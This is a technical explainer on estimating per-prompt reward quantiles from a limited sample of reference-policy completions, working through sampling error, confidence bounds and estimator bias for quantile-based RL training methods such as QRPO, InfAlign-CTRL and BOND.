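# Estimating per-prompt reward quantiles from finite samples of a reference policy

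## What a per-prompt reward quantile is and how training uses it

A per-prompt reward quantile ranks a language model's answer against a fixed model's answers to the same prompt. The fixed model answers the prompt many times, and the same reward function scores every answer, including the one being ranked. The quantile is the share of the fixed model's answers that score no higher than that answer. An answer with quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them. Several methods published since 2024 for training language models by reinforcement learning use this quantile, or a function of it, in place of the raw score.

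Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. They first train a network to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions, and finally use reinforcement learning to shift it towards answers that people or automatic checks rate more highly. The quantile serves as the reward in this last stage. It depends on every answer the fixed model could give, so developers can't compute it exactly and instead estimate it from a limited sample of those answers.

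### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible completion y of a prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the trained policy starts as a copy of it.

A reward model is a second network, r(x, y), that turns a prompt and a completion into a single number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of completions that people have compared, so that the preferred one gets the higher score. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on just one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so raw scores have no common zero across prompts. Their spread also varies. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 reference completions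 for each of ten random prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the points lay well off a straight line, by an amount that depended on the prompt. A raw score of 1.0 may therefore be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another.

Most of these training methods share one objective. For each prompt they maximise

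E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over completions from the trained policy π. The KL divergence is the average, over those same completions, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The KL penalty β sets the price of moving away: a large β keeps the trained policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it go far in pursuit of reward. The penalty helps to preserve the model's fluency and general skills, and it limits how hard training can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

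This objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and divides by the partition function Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π* / π_ref) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

If Z were available, training could be ordinary regression: for each completion, adjust the policy until the left side equals the right.

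Z(x) is hard to estimate because it is the average of exp(r/β) over reference completions, and rare, very high scores dominate that average. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take more than 10^40 samples per prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, avoids this problem by comparing two completions of the same prompt, since Z(x) cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. However, DPO needs pairs and learns only which member of a pair is better. Using quantiles also avoids the problem, because their distribution under the reference policy is known in advance.

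### The true quantile and its uniform distribution

For one prompt x, the cumulative distribution function of rewards gives the probability that a random reference completion y′ scores at most s:

F(x, s) = P[ r(x, y′) ≤ s ], with y′ drawn from π_ref.

The true quantile of a completion y is this function evaluated at the completion's reward, p(x, y) = F(x, r(x, y)). It lies between 0 and 1, and a completion with a higher reward never has a lower quantile. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards, such as multiplying them by ten, leaves p unchanged, so p does not depend on the reward model's arbitrary units.

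The average of p over a policy's completions is the policy's win rate against the reference, which is the probability that a completion from the policy outscores a random reference completion, if ties count as half a win. Balashankar and colleagues build on this identity, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) relates win rates to expected quantiles similarly. A method that rewards p itself therefore maximises the win rate under the reward model.

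Now draw the completion from the reference policy itself, and suppose that rewards are continuous, so that two completions practically never share a score. How likely is a quantile of at most 0.3? That happens exactly when the completion's score falls in the lowest 30% of reference scores, and a reference completion has a 30% chance of landing there. The same argument works for any level α between 0 and 1:

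P[ p ≤ α ] = P[ r(x, y) ≤ F⁻¹(x, α) ] = F(x, F⁻¹(x, α)) = α.

A variable with this property has the uniform distribution on [0, 1], which is an old result in statistics. It is useful here because the distribution does not depend on the prompt, the reference policy or the reward model. Reference completions may score between 3.0 and 3.1 on one prompt and between −5 and 4 on another, but their quantiles are spread evenly over the interval in both cases.

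The quantiles are uniform only when the reward is continuous and the completions come from the reference policy. A reward with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail, produces many ties, so its quantiles are not uniform. Completions from a better model, or from the trained policy once it has improved, have quantiles concentrated towards 1.

With the distribution settled, the partition function for a quantile reward is a short integral:

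Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

It is one number for all prompts. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,203.

### QRPO: regression on the quantile

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, puts this constant into the regression described above. Its loss for a completion y is

( p(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) )²,

averaged over the training data, where π_θ is the policy in training. Before training starts, the developer draws K completions per prompt from the reference policy, scores them and stores the scores. These are the reference samples. During training the program replaces the true quantile p with the estimated quantile p̂, the share of the K stored scores that are no higher than the score of y. The completions in the training data can come from anywhere: an existing dataset, a stronger model, or the reference policy itself.

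The constant β log Z acts as a threshold for p. At the first training step the policy equals the reference, so the log-ratio in the loss is zero and only p − β log Z remains. The update therefore makes a completion more likely if p is above the threshold and less likely if it is below. The table gives the thresholds that Matrenok and colleagues list for three values of β. Its last column, which follows from the exact solution, gives the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a completion at the top of the scale.

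| β | Threshold (β log Z) | Reference completions above the threshold | Multiplier at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% | 1,000 |

At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.77, so a completion that beats three quarters of the reference model's answers still loses probability. The optimal policy makes the best completions ten times as likely as before, and because probabilities must sum to one, others must become less likely. A completion of median quality becomes about fifteen times less likely, and one at the bottom about 2,200 times less likely. For small β the threshold is close to 1 − β log(1/β), so it approaches 1 as the penalty weakens.

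In actual training runs, the probabilities moved as this account predicts. Matrenok and colleagues trained on a dataset that pairs a better ("chosen") completion with a worse ("rejected") one for each prompt. The chosen completions had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the probabilities of chosen completions rose and those of rejected ones fell. At β of 0.01 and below, where the threshold exceeds 0.91, both fell. Training can still work then, because lowering the probabilities of poor completions more than those of good ones shifts probability towards better completions that are not in the dataset. The best chat model in the study used β = 0.0003. However, the researchers advise against such a weak penalty in broad training pipelines, because they saw models improve quickly under small β and then deteriorate sharply.

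QRPO has also had one large trial outside the lab that devised it. *Apertus* (2025) describes a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers compared QRPO with DPO for the final alignment stage. The two methods did about equally well on the smaller model and QRPO did better on the larger, so the developers adopted a version of QRPO that normalises for completion length. Their rewards came from two sources with different units, a conventional reward model for everyday topics and a language model grading from 1 to 9 for controversial ones. Ranking rewards within each prompt makes such a mixture easier to handle. The successor models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) use DPO instead, with a further self-distillation stage for the smaller one.

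### InfAlign-CTRL and BOND: exponentials and logarithms

Basic QRPO uses the quantile directly, while other methods first apply a transformation f to it. The partition function then becomes the integral of exp(f(t)/β) over t from 0 to 1, which is still the same constant for every prompt. The choice of f determines which part of the quantile scale matters most in training.

Developers often do more with a finished model than take its first answer. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N completions and keep the one with the highest reward. Training a model to give good single answers is slightly wrong for this use, because what matters is the quality of its best attempts. InfAlign-CTRL, from Balashankar and colleagues at Google, is designed for such cases. It estimates the quantile p (which it calls the "calibrated reward"), applies an exponential, and maximises the result under the usual KL penalty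 with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For best-of-N, the reward is exp(t·p) with a positive t. If t is 10, moving from quantile 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the reward by about 2.7, and nearly all of the incentive is at the top of the scale. For safety against an attacker who tries N times and keeps the worst answer, the reward is −exp(t·p) with a negative t, which concentrates the incentive at the bottom.

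When rewards are continuous, uniformity makes the theoretical trade-off between win rate and KL divergence the same for every reference policy and reward model. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore compare transformations and choose t by calculation before training anything large. The calculation favoured t = 10 for best-of-4, and the training results supported this choice. The trained models beat the strongest competing method by up to 3 percentage points of best-of-N win rate on helpfulness and up to 8 on summarisation.

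The aim of BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) is to get the quality of best-of-N sampling out of a single completion. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train the policy to imitate the distribution that best-of-N sampling would produce. The quantile enters through a simple count. A given completion comes out on top if it is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all score no higher, which each of them does with probability p. With continuous rewards, best-of-N sampling therefore multiplies the reference probability of a completion by

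N · p^(N−1).

Best-of-N sampling is the exact solution of the ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement-learning objective when the reward is log p, the logarithm of the quantile, and β = 1/(N − 1). N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty. BOND combines a policy gradient on this reward with imitation of actual best-of-N samples. In its practical version, the reference policy is also updated during training to follow the trained policy. Google used this version to train several of its open Gemma models.

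A reward equal to the logarithm of the quantile p is steepest at low quantiles. Moving from quantile 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12, so the reward mainly discourages bad completions. The exponential that InfAlign-CTRL uses for best-of-N is steepest at high quantiles. Yet the optimal policies under log p and p are closer than one would expect from the two reward curves. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the optimal QRPO policy as approximating best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 at β = 0.1. Best-of-11, the optimal policy under log p at this β, raises the probability of completions whose quantile exceeds about 0.79, against 0.77 for QRPO. In preliminary experiments, though, the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile as a QRPO reward. The researchers attribute such differences to the training path, since real runs seldom reach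 the optimum.

### One prompt with ten reference samples

Suppose a developer has drawn K = 10 reference samples for one prompt, and the reward model has given them these scores, in ascending order:

−1.2, −0.6, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 2.0.

The training data contain another completion of the same prompt, with a score of 1.0. Eight of the ten reference scores are at or below 1.0, so p̂ = 0.8. Under QRPO with β = 0.1, this is just above the threshold of 0.77, so the first update raises the completion's probability toward the regression target, which corresponds to about 1.35 times its reference probability. BOND would take the logarithm of the same estimate, giving a reward of −0.22. Any score from 0.9 up to just under 1.3 would have given the same p̂, and scores of 2.1 and 6.0 would both give 1.0, because a quantile doesn't reflect the distance between scores.

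The margin above the threshold is small. If the eighth reference sample had scored 1.1 instead of 0.9, p̂ would be 0.7 and the target would be half the reference probability. Training would then lower the completion's probability instead of raising it, even though the completion and the reward model were the same. So it matters how far an estimate from ten or a hundred samples can be from the true quantile, and whether the errors average out over many completions or shift the policy in one direction.

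The ten scores and the new completion's score are all different here. With a coarser reward, ties would often occur, and the developer would have to decide whether an equal score counts in full, by half or not at all. Sampling also takes compute, because the reference model must write ten completions for every prompt in the training set and the reward model must score them all. The ten scores describe the model as it was before training. Once the trained policy regularly scores above 2.0 on this prompt, those completions all receive p̂ = 1.0, and the reward no longer distinguishes between them. A developer can then draw new reference samples from the improved policy, but the quantile will measure progress against a different model.

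## How far the estimate can be from the true quantile

The completion in the example had an estimated quantile of 0.8, just above the QRPO threshold of 0.77. Another ten samples from the same reference policy could easily have given a different estimate. Counting the reference samples that score no higher than a given completion is like counting heads in K tosses of a biased coin, so elementary probability is enough to work out how much the estimate varies.

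### The error of a single estimate

Take a completion y with true quantile p. Each reference sample scores no higher than y with probability p, independently of the others, so the number that do has a binomial distribution with mean Kp and variance Kp(1 − p). Dividing by K gives p̂, with mean p and standard deviation

√( p(1 − p) / K ).

Matrenok and colleagues derive the same formula for QRPO. The estimate has mean p, so it is unbiased, and its errors average to zero over many fresh sets of reference samples. It may become biased if a method transforms it. The formula also requires that y is not one of the K samples. QRPO allows developers to reuse reference completions as training data, and if a completion stays in its own reference set, it is always included in its own count, which raises its expected quantile by (1 − p)/K.

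The table gives the standard deviation of p̂ for three true quantiles.

| True quantile p | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0031 |

The estimate's error is largest for completions of median quality and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. It is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

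For the completion in the example, with p = 0.8 and K = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.13, four times the margin of 0.03 over the threshold. If its true quantile is 0.8, ten reference samples will give an estimate of 0.7 or less 32% of the time, and QRPO's first update will then lower the probability of a completion that it should raise. The update makes this error 19% of the time with 100 samples and about 1% of the time with 1,000. A count of eight out of ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true quantile from 0.44, slightly worse than the reference model's median answer, to 0.97, among its best.

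The KL penalty β determines how much such an error matters at the end of training. QRPO's target for log(π_θ / π_ref) is p̂/β − log Z, so any error in p̂ is divided by β. At β = 0.1, if one of ten reference rewards falls on the other side of y's reward, the target probability changes by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.01, it changes by a factor of about 22,000. Early updates are less sensitive because their direction and relative size depend on p̂ − β log Z, where the error is not divided by β.

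### A guarantee for every completion of a prompt

The binomial formula describes one completion, chosen without looking at the reference samples. InfAlign-CTRL needs more than that, since the policy keeps writing new completions of the same prompt during training and the program ranks all of them against the same K scores. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the largest error anywhere on the scale. For one prompt, with probability at least 1 − δ,

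max over all y of |p̂ − p| ≤ √( log(2/δ) / (2K) ).

The bound holds for any reward distribution. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is 3.69, so with K = 100, the number Balashankar and colleagues used, every estimate for the prompt is within 0.136 of the true quantile. With K = 10 the bound is 0.43, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 738 samples per prompt, and 0.01 takes about 18,400.

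These figures apply to only one prompt at a time. In a training set of 10,000 prompts, the estimation error could be expected to exceed the 95% bound on up to 500 of them. A developer can cover all 10,000 at once by replacing δ with δ/10,000, which widens the bound at K = 100 from 0.136 to 0.25.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published their inequality in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990, so no sharper bound of the same form is available (Reeve, 2024, *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*). But the bound is much wider than necessary for a single completion. At K = 100, the usual 95% range of two standard deviations is about ±0.10 for a completion at the median, ±0.06 at p = 0.9 and ±0.02 at p = 0.99. The DKW bound is wider partly because it covers the largest error across all possible scores. It also has the same width everywhere,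 so it must be wide enough for the median even when the completion is near the top.

*On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) shows that an error bound proportional to √(p(1 − p)) can hold for all scores simultaneously, except near the extreme ends. Covering all these scores at once adds a factor that grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of K, and the paper proves that this factor is unavoidable. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't be used to calculate a bound for K = 100.

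Reeve's local version does have explicit constants. For completions in the top tenth of the scale and K = 100, it limits overestimates to 0.065 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.122 from the one-sided form of DKW. Applying the same theorem to the reversed scale limits underestimates to 0.081. DKW therefore overstates the possible error for these completions by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A developer who sets K from DKW alone will draw more samples than necessary for them, at least if the aim is a small absolute error.

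### Resolution and the upper tail

Absolute error can be misleading for quantiles near 1. With K reference samples, p̂ can take only K + 1 values, spaced 1/K apart. It must be 0 or 1 if there is one sample, and it cannot fall between 0.9 and 1 if there are ten.

At β = 0.01 the QRPO threshold is 0.954. Because of this spacing, with 21 or fewer samples a completion's estimated quantile exceeds the threshold only if the completion scores at least as high as every sample. A completion with true quantile p does this with probability p^K. With K = 10, a completion at p = 0.9, which should lose probability, exceeds the threshold 35% of the time, and one at p = 0.99, which should gain probability, falls below it about 10% of the time. At β = 0.001 the threshold is 0.993, and even with 100 samples a completion must score at least as high as all of them.

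For a completion at p = 0.99 with K = 100, the standard deviation of p̂ is 0.01, which is as large as the distance to the top, 1 − p. On average, one of the 100 reference samples scores higher than this completion. The actual number is zero in 37% of draws, one in 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%, which gives estimates of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, and 0.97 or lower. The developer therefore can't distinguish an answer that one reference completion in 100 would beat from an answer that one in 1,000 would beat.

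In general, the relative error of 1 − p̂ is √( p / ((1 − p)K) ). Reducing it to 10% at p = 0.99 takes 9,900 samples. Bartl and Mendelson note that when the tail probability is very small relative to the sample size, the error is about as large as the true or the estimated probability, whichever is greater. With 100 samples and a true tail probability of 0.001, the estimate is usually zero and otherwise at least ten times too high.

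Whether this matters depends on β. Under the optimal QRPO policy, 1 − p averages about β, so at β = 0.01 the typical completion lies at p = 0.99. Moving a completion by β along the quantile scale changes its target probability by a factor of 2.7. It is therefore useful to measure error as the standard deviation divided by β, which is roughly 1/√(Kβ) for a typical completion. With 100 samples, this ratio is 0.3 at β = 0.1 but 1.0 at β = 0.01. A developer who weakens the penalty β tenfold needs about ten times as many reference samples to estimate the quantiles of the best completions equally well by this measure.

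### Errors shared by completions of one prompt

If the stored reference samples for a prompt happen to be weak, every completion of that prompt looks better than it is. Errors for completions of the same prompt are therefore correlated, which helps some uses of the estimate and hurts others.

Comparing two completions is easier, because sampling error can't reverse their order. If b scores higher than a, the estimated quantile of b minus that of a is the share of reference samples that score above a but no higher than b. This share can't be negative, though it is zero when no sample falls in that range, and the two completions then receive the same estimate. Balashankar and colleagues prove that true quantiles preserve the order of the rewards by showing that b does at least as well as a against each reference completion. The same argument applies to any finite set of samples.

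The gap between the two estimates is also more accurate than the estimates themselves. If the true quantiles differ by d, the estimated gap has standard deviation √(d(1 − d)/K). For example, if a is at 0.80, b is at 0.85 and K = 100, the standard deviation is 0.022. If the developer had drawn a separate set of 100 samples for each completion, the standard deviation would be 0.054, and b would come out below a about 15% of the time. With the shared set, the only possible ranking error is a tie, which happens 0.6% of the time with 100 samples and 60% of the time with ten.

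Averages, by contrast, are affected, because scoring more completions of the same prompt doesn't remove the part of the error they share. If a developer scores an unlimited number of fresh reference completions against a fixed set of K samples, their true quantiles average exactly 0.5, but their estimated quantiles average 0.5 plus an error with standard deviation 1/√(12K), which is 0.09 for ten samples. The typical error for a single random reference completion is 0.13, so half of the error variance remains however many completions the developer adds. Repeated passes over the training data don't help either when the reference scores stay the same. Only new reference samples, or averaging over other prompts with their own samples, will reduce the shared error.

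The harm from a shared error depends on the training method. Adding one constant to the reward of every completion of a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the partition function absorbs it. InfAlign-CTRL maximises the KL-regularised objective directly, so a uniform shift does not change its optimum when it uses the quantile without a transformation. QRPO fixes the partition function at its theoretical value and compares each estimate with a fixed threshold, so the same shift moves every target for that prompt. Real errors vanish at both ends of the scale, so they are not quite uniform shifts, but neighbouring completions have similar errors. In the example, the errors for completions at 0.80 and 0.85 have a correlation of 0.84. If an unlucky set of samples pushes one estimate below the threshold, the other is likely to move down too.

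### Comparison with estimating the partition function

QRPO accepts this noise so that it need not estimate β log Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over reference completions. Matrenok and colleagues compare the two kinds of noise under the assumption that rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For n samples they obtain

standard deviation of β log Ẑ ≈ (β/√n) · √( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 ).

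With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100, and cancelling it takes about that many samples. The paper's figure of 10^40 comes from this, although e^100 is closer to 10^43. By contrast, the quantile estimate has a standard deviation of at most 0.16 with ten samples.

The formula for Ẑ holds only when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²), so it does not apply at n = 10, the sample size for which Matrenok and colleagues plot the comparison. The main problem there is bias. The true value of β log Z is σ²/(2β) = 5, but the largest of ten Gaussian rewards averages only 1.5, and since that one reward dominates the sum, the estimate is near 1.3. It varies by only about 0.6 from one set of ten samples to another, so it is consistently far too low. Training would then raise the probability of many completions that it should lower.

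Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, and research on it gives a sharper figure for the number of samples needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, this number is about exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. Here the target is the optimal policy and the samples come from the reference policy. For Gaussian rewards, D is σ²/(2β²), which is 50 in this case, so the estimate needs about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, samples. This is the square root of the QRPO figure, but still too many to draw. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, also explains why the estimates are low. When there are too few samples, they usually don't include the ones that carry most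 of the weight.

These numbers depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption, particularly its unlimited upper tail. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and estimates β log Z by the same kind of averaging. This is feasible because the estimate depends only on the share of correct reference answers. Suppose that share is 20% and β = 0.1, so β log Z is 0.84. Ten samples contain no correct answer 11% of the time, which makes the estimate 0. Otherwise the estimate is nearly always within 0.07 of the true value, which is better than most quantile estimates from ten samples. Matrenok and colleagues limit their claim to approximately continuous rewards and leave the comparison open for rewards with few possible values.

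Even for Gaussian rewards, using β = 0.1 on both sides exaggerates the contrast, because β has to change in proportion to the scale of the reward, as Matrenok and colleagues note. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.3 for quantile rewards and 50 for raw rewards with σ = 1. Those raw rewards would produce a divergence of 1.3 at β of about 0.62, where the noise in log Ẑ is about 3.5/√n once n is well above 14. The noise in QRPO's target, p̂ divided by β, is 5/√n at β = 0.1 for a completion at the median and 3/√n for one at p = 0.9. So for equally large changes to the policy, a few hundred samples would give similar noise with raw or quantile rewards.

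The quantile estimate still has two advantages in this matched comparison. It is unbiased with any number of samples, even one, whereas log Ẑ is too low on average when n is small. The noise in the quantile estimate also doesn't depend on how widely a prompt's rewards are spread, which matters because a developer normally sets a single β for all prompts. If β is 0.62 and one prompt has σ = 3 instead of 1, the number of samples needed to estimate Z for that prompt under the importance-sampling rule rises from about four to more than 100,000, while the quantile's error stays the same.

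## When sampling noise becomes a systematic bias

Noise in individual quantile estimates does little harm if the errors cancel over many prompts. They cancel when a training method uses the estimate p̂ directly and the completion being scored is not one of the reference samples. Taking a logarithm, power or exponential of p̂, or including the completion among its own reference samples, introduces a bias that more training prompts won't remove. The developer then needs more reference samples per prompt or a different estimator.

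### Why one reference sample can be enough

QRPO minimises a squared error. Write m for the number that the policy supplies to the comparison, β log Z + β log(π_θ / π_ref). Averaged over all the reference sets that the developer might have drawn, the loss for one completion is

E[ (p̂ − m)² ] = (p − m)² + p(1 − p)/K.

The last term, the binomial variance, doesn't depend on the policy, so the loss is lowest at m = p for any K. The gradient is also right on average at every step, because p̂ enters it linearly.

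This holds even for K = 1, where p̂ is either 0 or 1. Take a completion with true quantile 0.8 and β = 0.1. The target for log(π_θ / π_ref) is 2.3 in 80% of draws and −7.7 in the other 20%. The average is 0.3, the same target the true quantile would give, which corresponds to 1.35 times the reference probability.

Matrenok and colleagues justify the squared error partly by the central limit theorem, which makes the noise in the target roughly Gaussian. The argument above holds without Gaussian noise, even with one sample, when the noise takes only two values. But it depends on the squared error being minimized at the mean. Absolute error is minimized at the median, and with K = 1 the median of p̂ is 1 for every completion better than the reference model's median answer.

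Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also use the reward linearly, so InfAlign-CTRL with an untransformed quantile has the same protection.

QRPO's stored reference scores never change, so their sampling errors can average out only across prompts, and only if the network treats similar prompts alike. A large network that sees the same data many times can instead learn each target separately, including its error.

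### Completions in their own reference set

When a developer reuses reference completions as training data and leaves each one in its own reference set, each completion's expected quantile estimate rises by (1 − p)/K, because one of its K comparisons is with itself and always succeeds, rather than succeeding with probability p. The ten reference scores in the earlier example would receive quantiles of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, which average 0.55, while the true quantiles of reference completions average 0.5.

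The bias is largest for the worst completions and vanishes for the best, so it narrows the scale by raising the low end. With ten samples and β = 0.1, it multiplies QRPO's target probability by about 1.6 for a median completion and by 2.7 for one at the bottom. Completions with true quantiles between 0.744 and 0.770 gain probability on average in the first update when they should lose it. Leaving the completion out and dividing by K − 1 makes the estimate unbiased again, with one fewer sample.

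Leaving a completion out of its own reference sample doesn't remove the bias if the developer chose it for its rank. In some experiments, Matrenok and colleagues trained on the best and worst of six completions from the starting model. Suppose those six also supplied the reference scores. The best would have an estimated quantile of 1 whether or not it was counted, but the true quantile of the best of six averages 6/7, or 0.86. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.14 makes the target probability about four times too high. A developer who selects completions by rank therefore needs separate reference samples to estimate their quantiles.

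### How a transformation changes the average

Now suppose that a method rewards f(p̂) for some transformation f. The number of reference samples that score no higher than the completion, n, is binomial, so the average reward for a completion with true quantile p is

f_K(p) = Σ f(n/K) · C(K, n) · pⁿ (1 − p)^(K − n), summed over n from 0 to K,

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. Mathematicians know f_K as the Bernstein polynomial of f. If f is increasing, so is f_K, and better completions still earn more on average. But the curve has a different shape, so the developer is in effect training with another transformation.

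With one sample, f_K is a straight line from f(0) to f(1). Any transformation with finite values at both ends then reduces to the plain quantile on a different scale, and all the care that went into choosing its shape is wasted. With more samples, the difference between f_K and f is roughly

f″(p) · p(1 − p) / (2K),

where f″ is the second derivative. The estimate overstates transformations that curve upwards, such as exponentials and powers above one, and understates those that curve downwards, such as the logarithm. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than the noise, which shrinks as 1/√K.

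The formula for f_K also limits which functions of p a correction can estimate without bias. Whatever numbers a developer assigns to the K + 1 possible counts, the expected value of those numbers is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. So K samples allow an unbiased estimate of p^5 if K is at least 5, but no fixed number of samples allows an unbiased estimate of log p or exp(tp).

### The logarithm

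A log-quantile reward fails when n is 0, because log 0 is minus infinity. This happens with probability (1 − p)^K. With K = 10, a completion at p = 0.1 scores below every reference sample 35% of the time. Averaged over completions drawn from the reference policy itself, the probability is 1/(K + 1), or about 6% for the 16 samples that Sessa and colleagues used in BOND's summarisation experiments.

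When the count is rarely zero, the general formula gives a bias of about −(1 − p)/(2Kp). With 16 samples, this is −0.03 at the median and −0.003 at p = 0.9. The approximation breaks down for bad completions. At p = 0.1 with ten samples, it predicts a bias of −0.45, but if the developer discards the zero counts, the average of log p̂ is −1.97, which is 0.33 above the true value of −2.30. This happens because the smallest remaining count is one in ten, so the estimate can't fall below log 0.1, which is the true value.

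*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, shows where this logarithm comes from in another method. It trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution and proves that the objective is at least

(N − 1) · E[ log F ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where F is the completion's quantile. Maximising this lower bound is reinforcement learning with a log-quantile reward. If a program replaces F with p̂, the factor N − 1 also multiplies the bias. For N = 8, K = 16 and a median completion, the error in the target log-probability is about −0.22, which makes the target probability 20% too low. The average of log p̂ never exceeds log p, so the substituted expression remains a lower bound on average. But the possible zero counts make that average minus infinity, so the program needs some floor on p̂, and a floor can push the expression above the true objective.

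Add-one smoothing, a common way to avoid zeros, replaces n/K with (n + 1)/(K + 2), as if the developer had seen one extra success and one extra failure. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) sometimes uses it to steady estimates from batches as small as four completions. When rewards are continuous, the true quantiles of completions from the reference policy are uniform, and those with count n have an average true quantile of exactly (n + 1)/(K + 2). Completions from a better model have true quantiles nearer 1, so smoothing pulls their estimates down too far.

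Smoothing also biases estimates that were unbiased, shifting their expected value by (1 − 2p)/(K + 2), towards 0.5. In the earlier example, smoothing turns the estimate of 0.8 into 9/12 = 0.75, which is below QRPO's threshold of 0.77, so the first update would lower the completion's probability instead of raising it. A method that regresses on the plain quantile should use the unsmoothed estimate.

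A better estimate of the logarithm follows from its series,

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The power (1 − p)^j is the probability that j reference samples all outscore the completion, and K samples give an unbiased estimate of it for every j up to K. Substituting these estimates into the series and dropping the terms beyond j = K gives a reward of −(1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/K), or zero if n = K. This reward is always finite, and its only bias comes from the dropped terms, which are negligible unless p is small.

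The table compares the average rewards these rules produce. It includes J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, which has its own rule for two samples.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log p | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| Log with add-one smoothing, K = 16 | −2.049 | −0.720 | −0.159 |
| Series rule, K = 16 | −2.232 | −0.693 | −0.105 |
| J-BOND rule, K = 2 | −2.246 | −0.693 | −0.028 |
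| Series rule, K = 2 | −1.305 | −0.625 | −0.105 |

With 16 samples and p = 0.9, smoothing makes the penalty about 50% too large, while the series rule is accurate to three decimals.

### J-BOND's two-sample reward

J-BOND draws one completion from the policy being trained and two from its reference model, which is also updated during training. With two samples, p̂ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Sessa and colleagues judged its logarithm too noisy to be informative, so they replaced it with a fixed penalty. The completion receives −log 16, or −2.77, if both reference samples outscore it, and 0 otherwise.

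The penalty α is set so that its average matches log p at the median, where p is a completion's reward quantile under the reference policy. Two independent reference samples both outscore the completion with probability (1 − p)², so a penalty applied only when both do averages α(1 − p)². At the median this is α/4, and setting it equal to log 0.5 gives α = −4 log 2 = −log 16.

Away from the median, J-BOND's average reward differs from log p mostly at high p. It is close to log p at p = 0.1 but only about a quarter the size of log p at p = 0.9. Its slope is 0.55 at p = 0.9, compared with 1.11 for the logarithm, and 0.06 at p = 0.99, compared with 1.01. The reward therefore gives little incentive to turn a good answer into an excellent one. As p approaches 0, log p falls without limit, while the J-BOND average stops at −2.77.

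The effect on the optimal policy is much smaller than these slopes suggest. J-BOND targets best-of-2 sampling, which multiplies reference probabilities by 2p (0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 at the three quantiles in the table). Maximising the J-BOND reward under the corresponding KL penalty, β = 1, would multiply them by 0.20, 0.96 and 1.86. The largest possible multiplier is 1.91 instead of 2. A crude estimate is acceptable here because J-BOND targets only a small change at a time. The program also draws new reference samples at every step, so the noise in the reward does average out.

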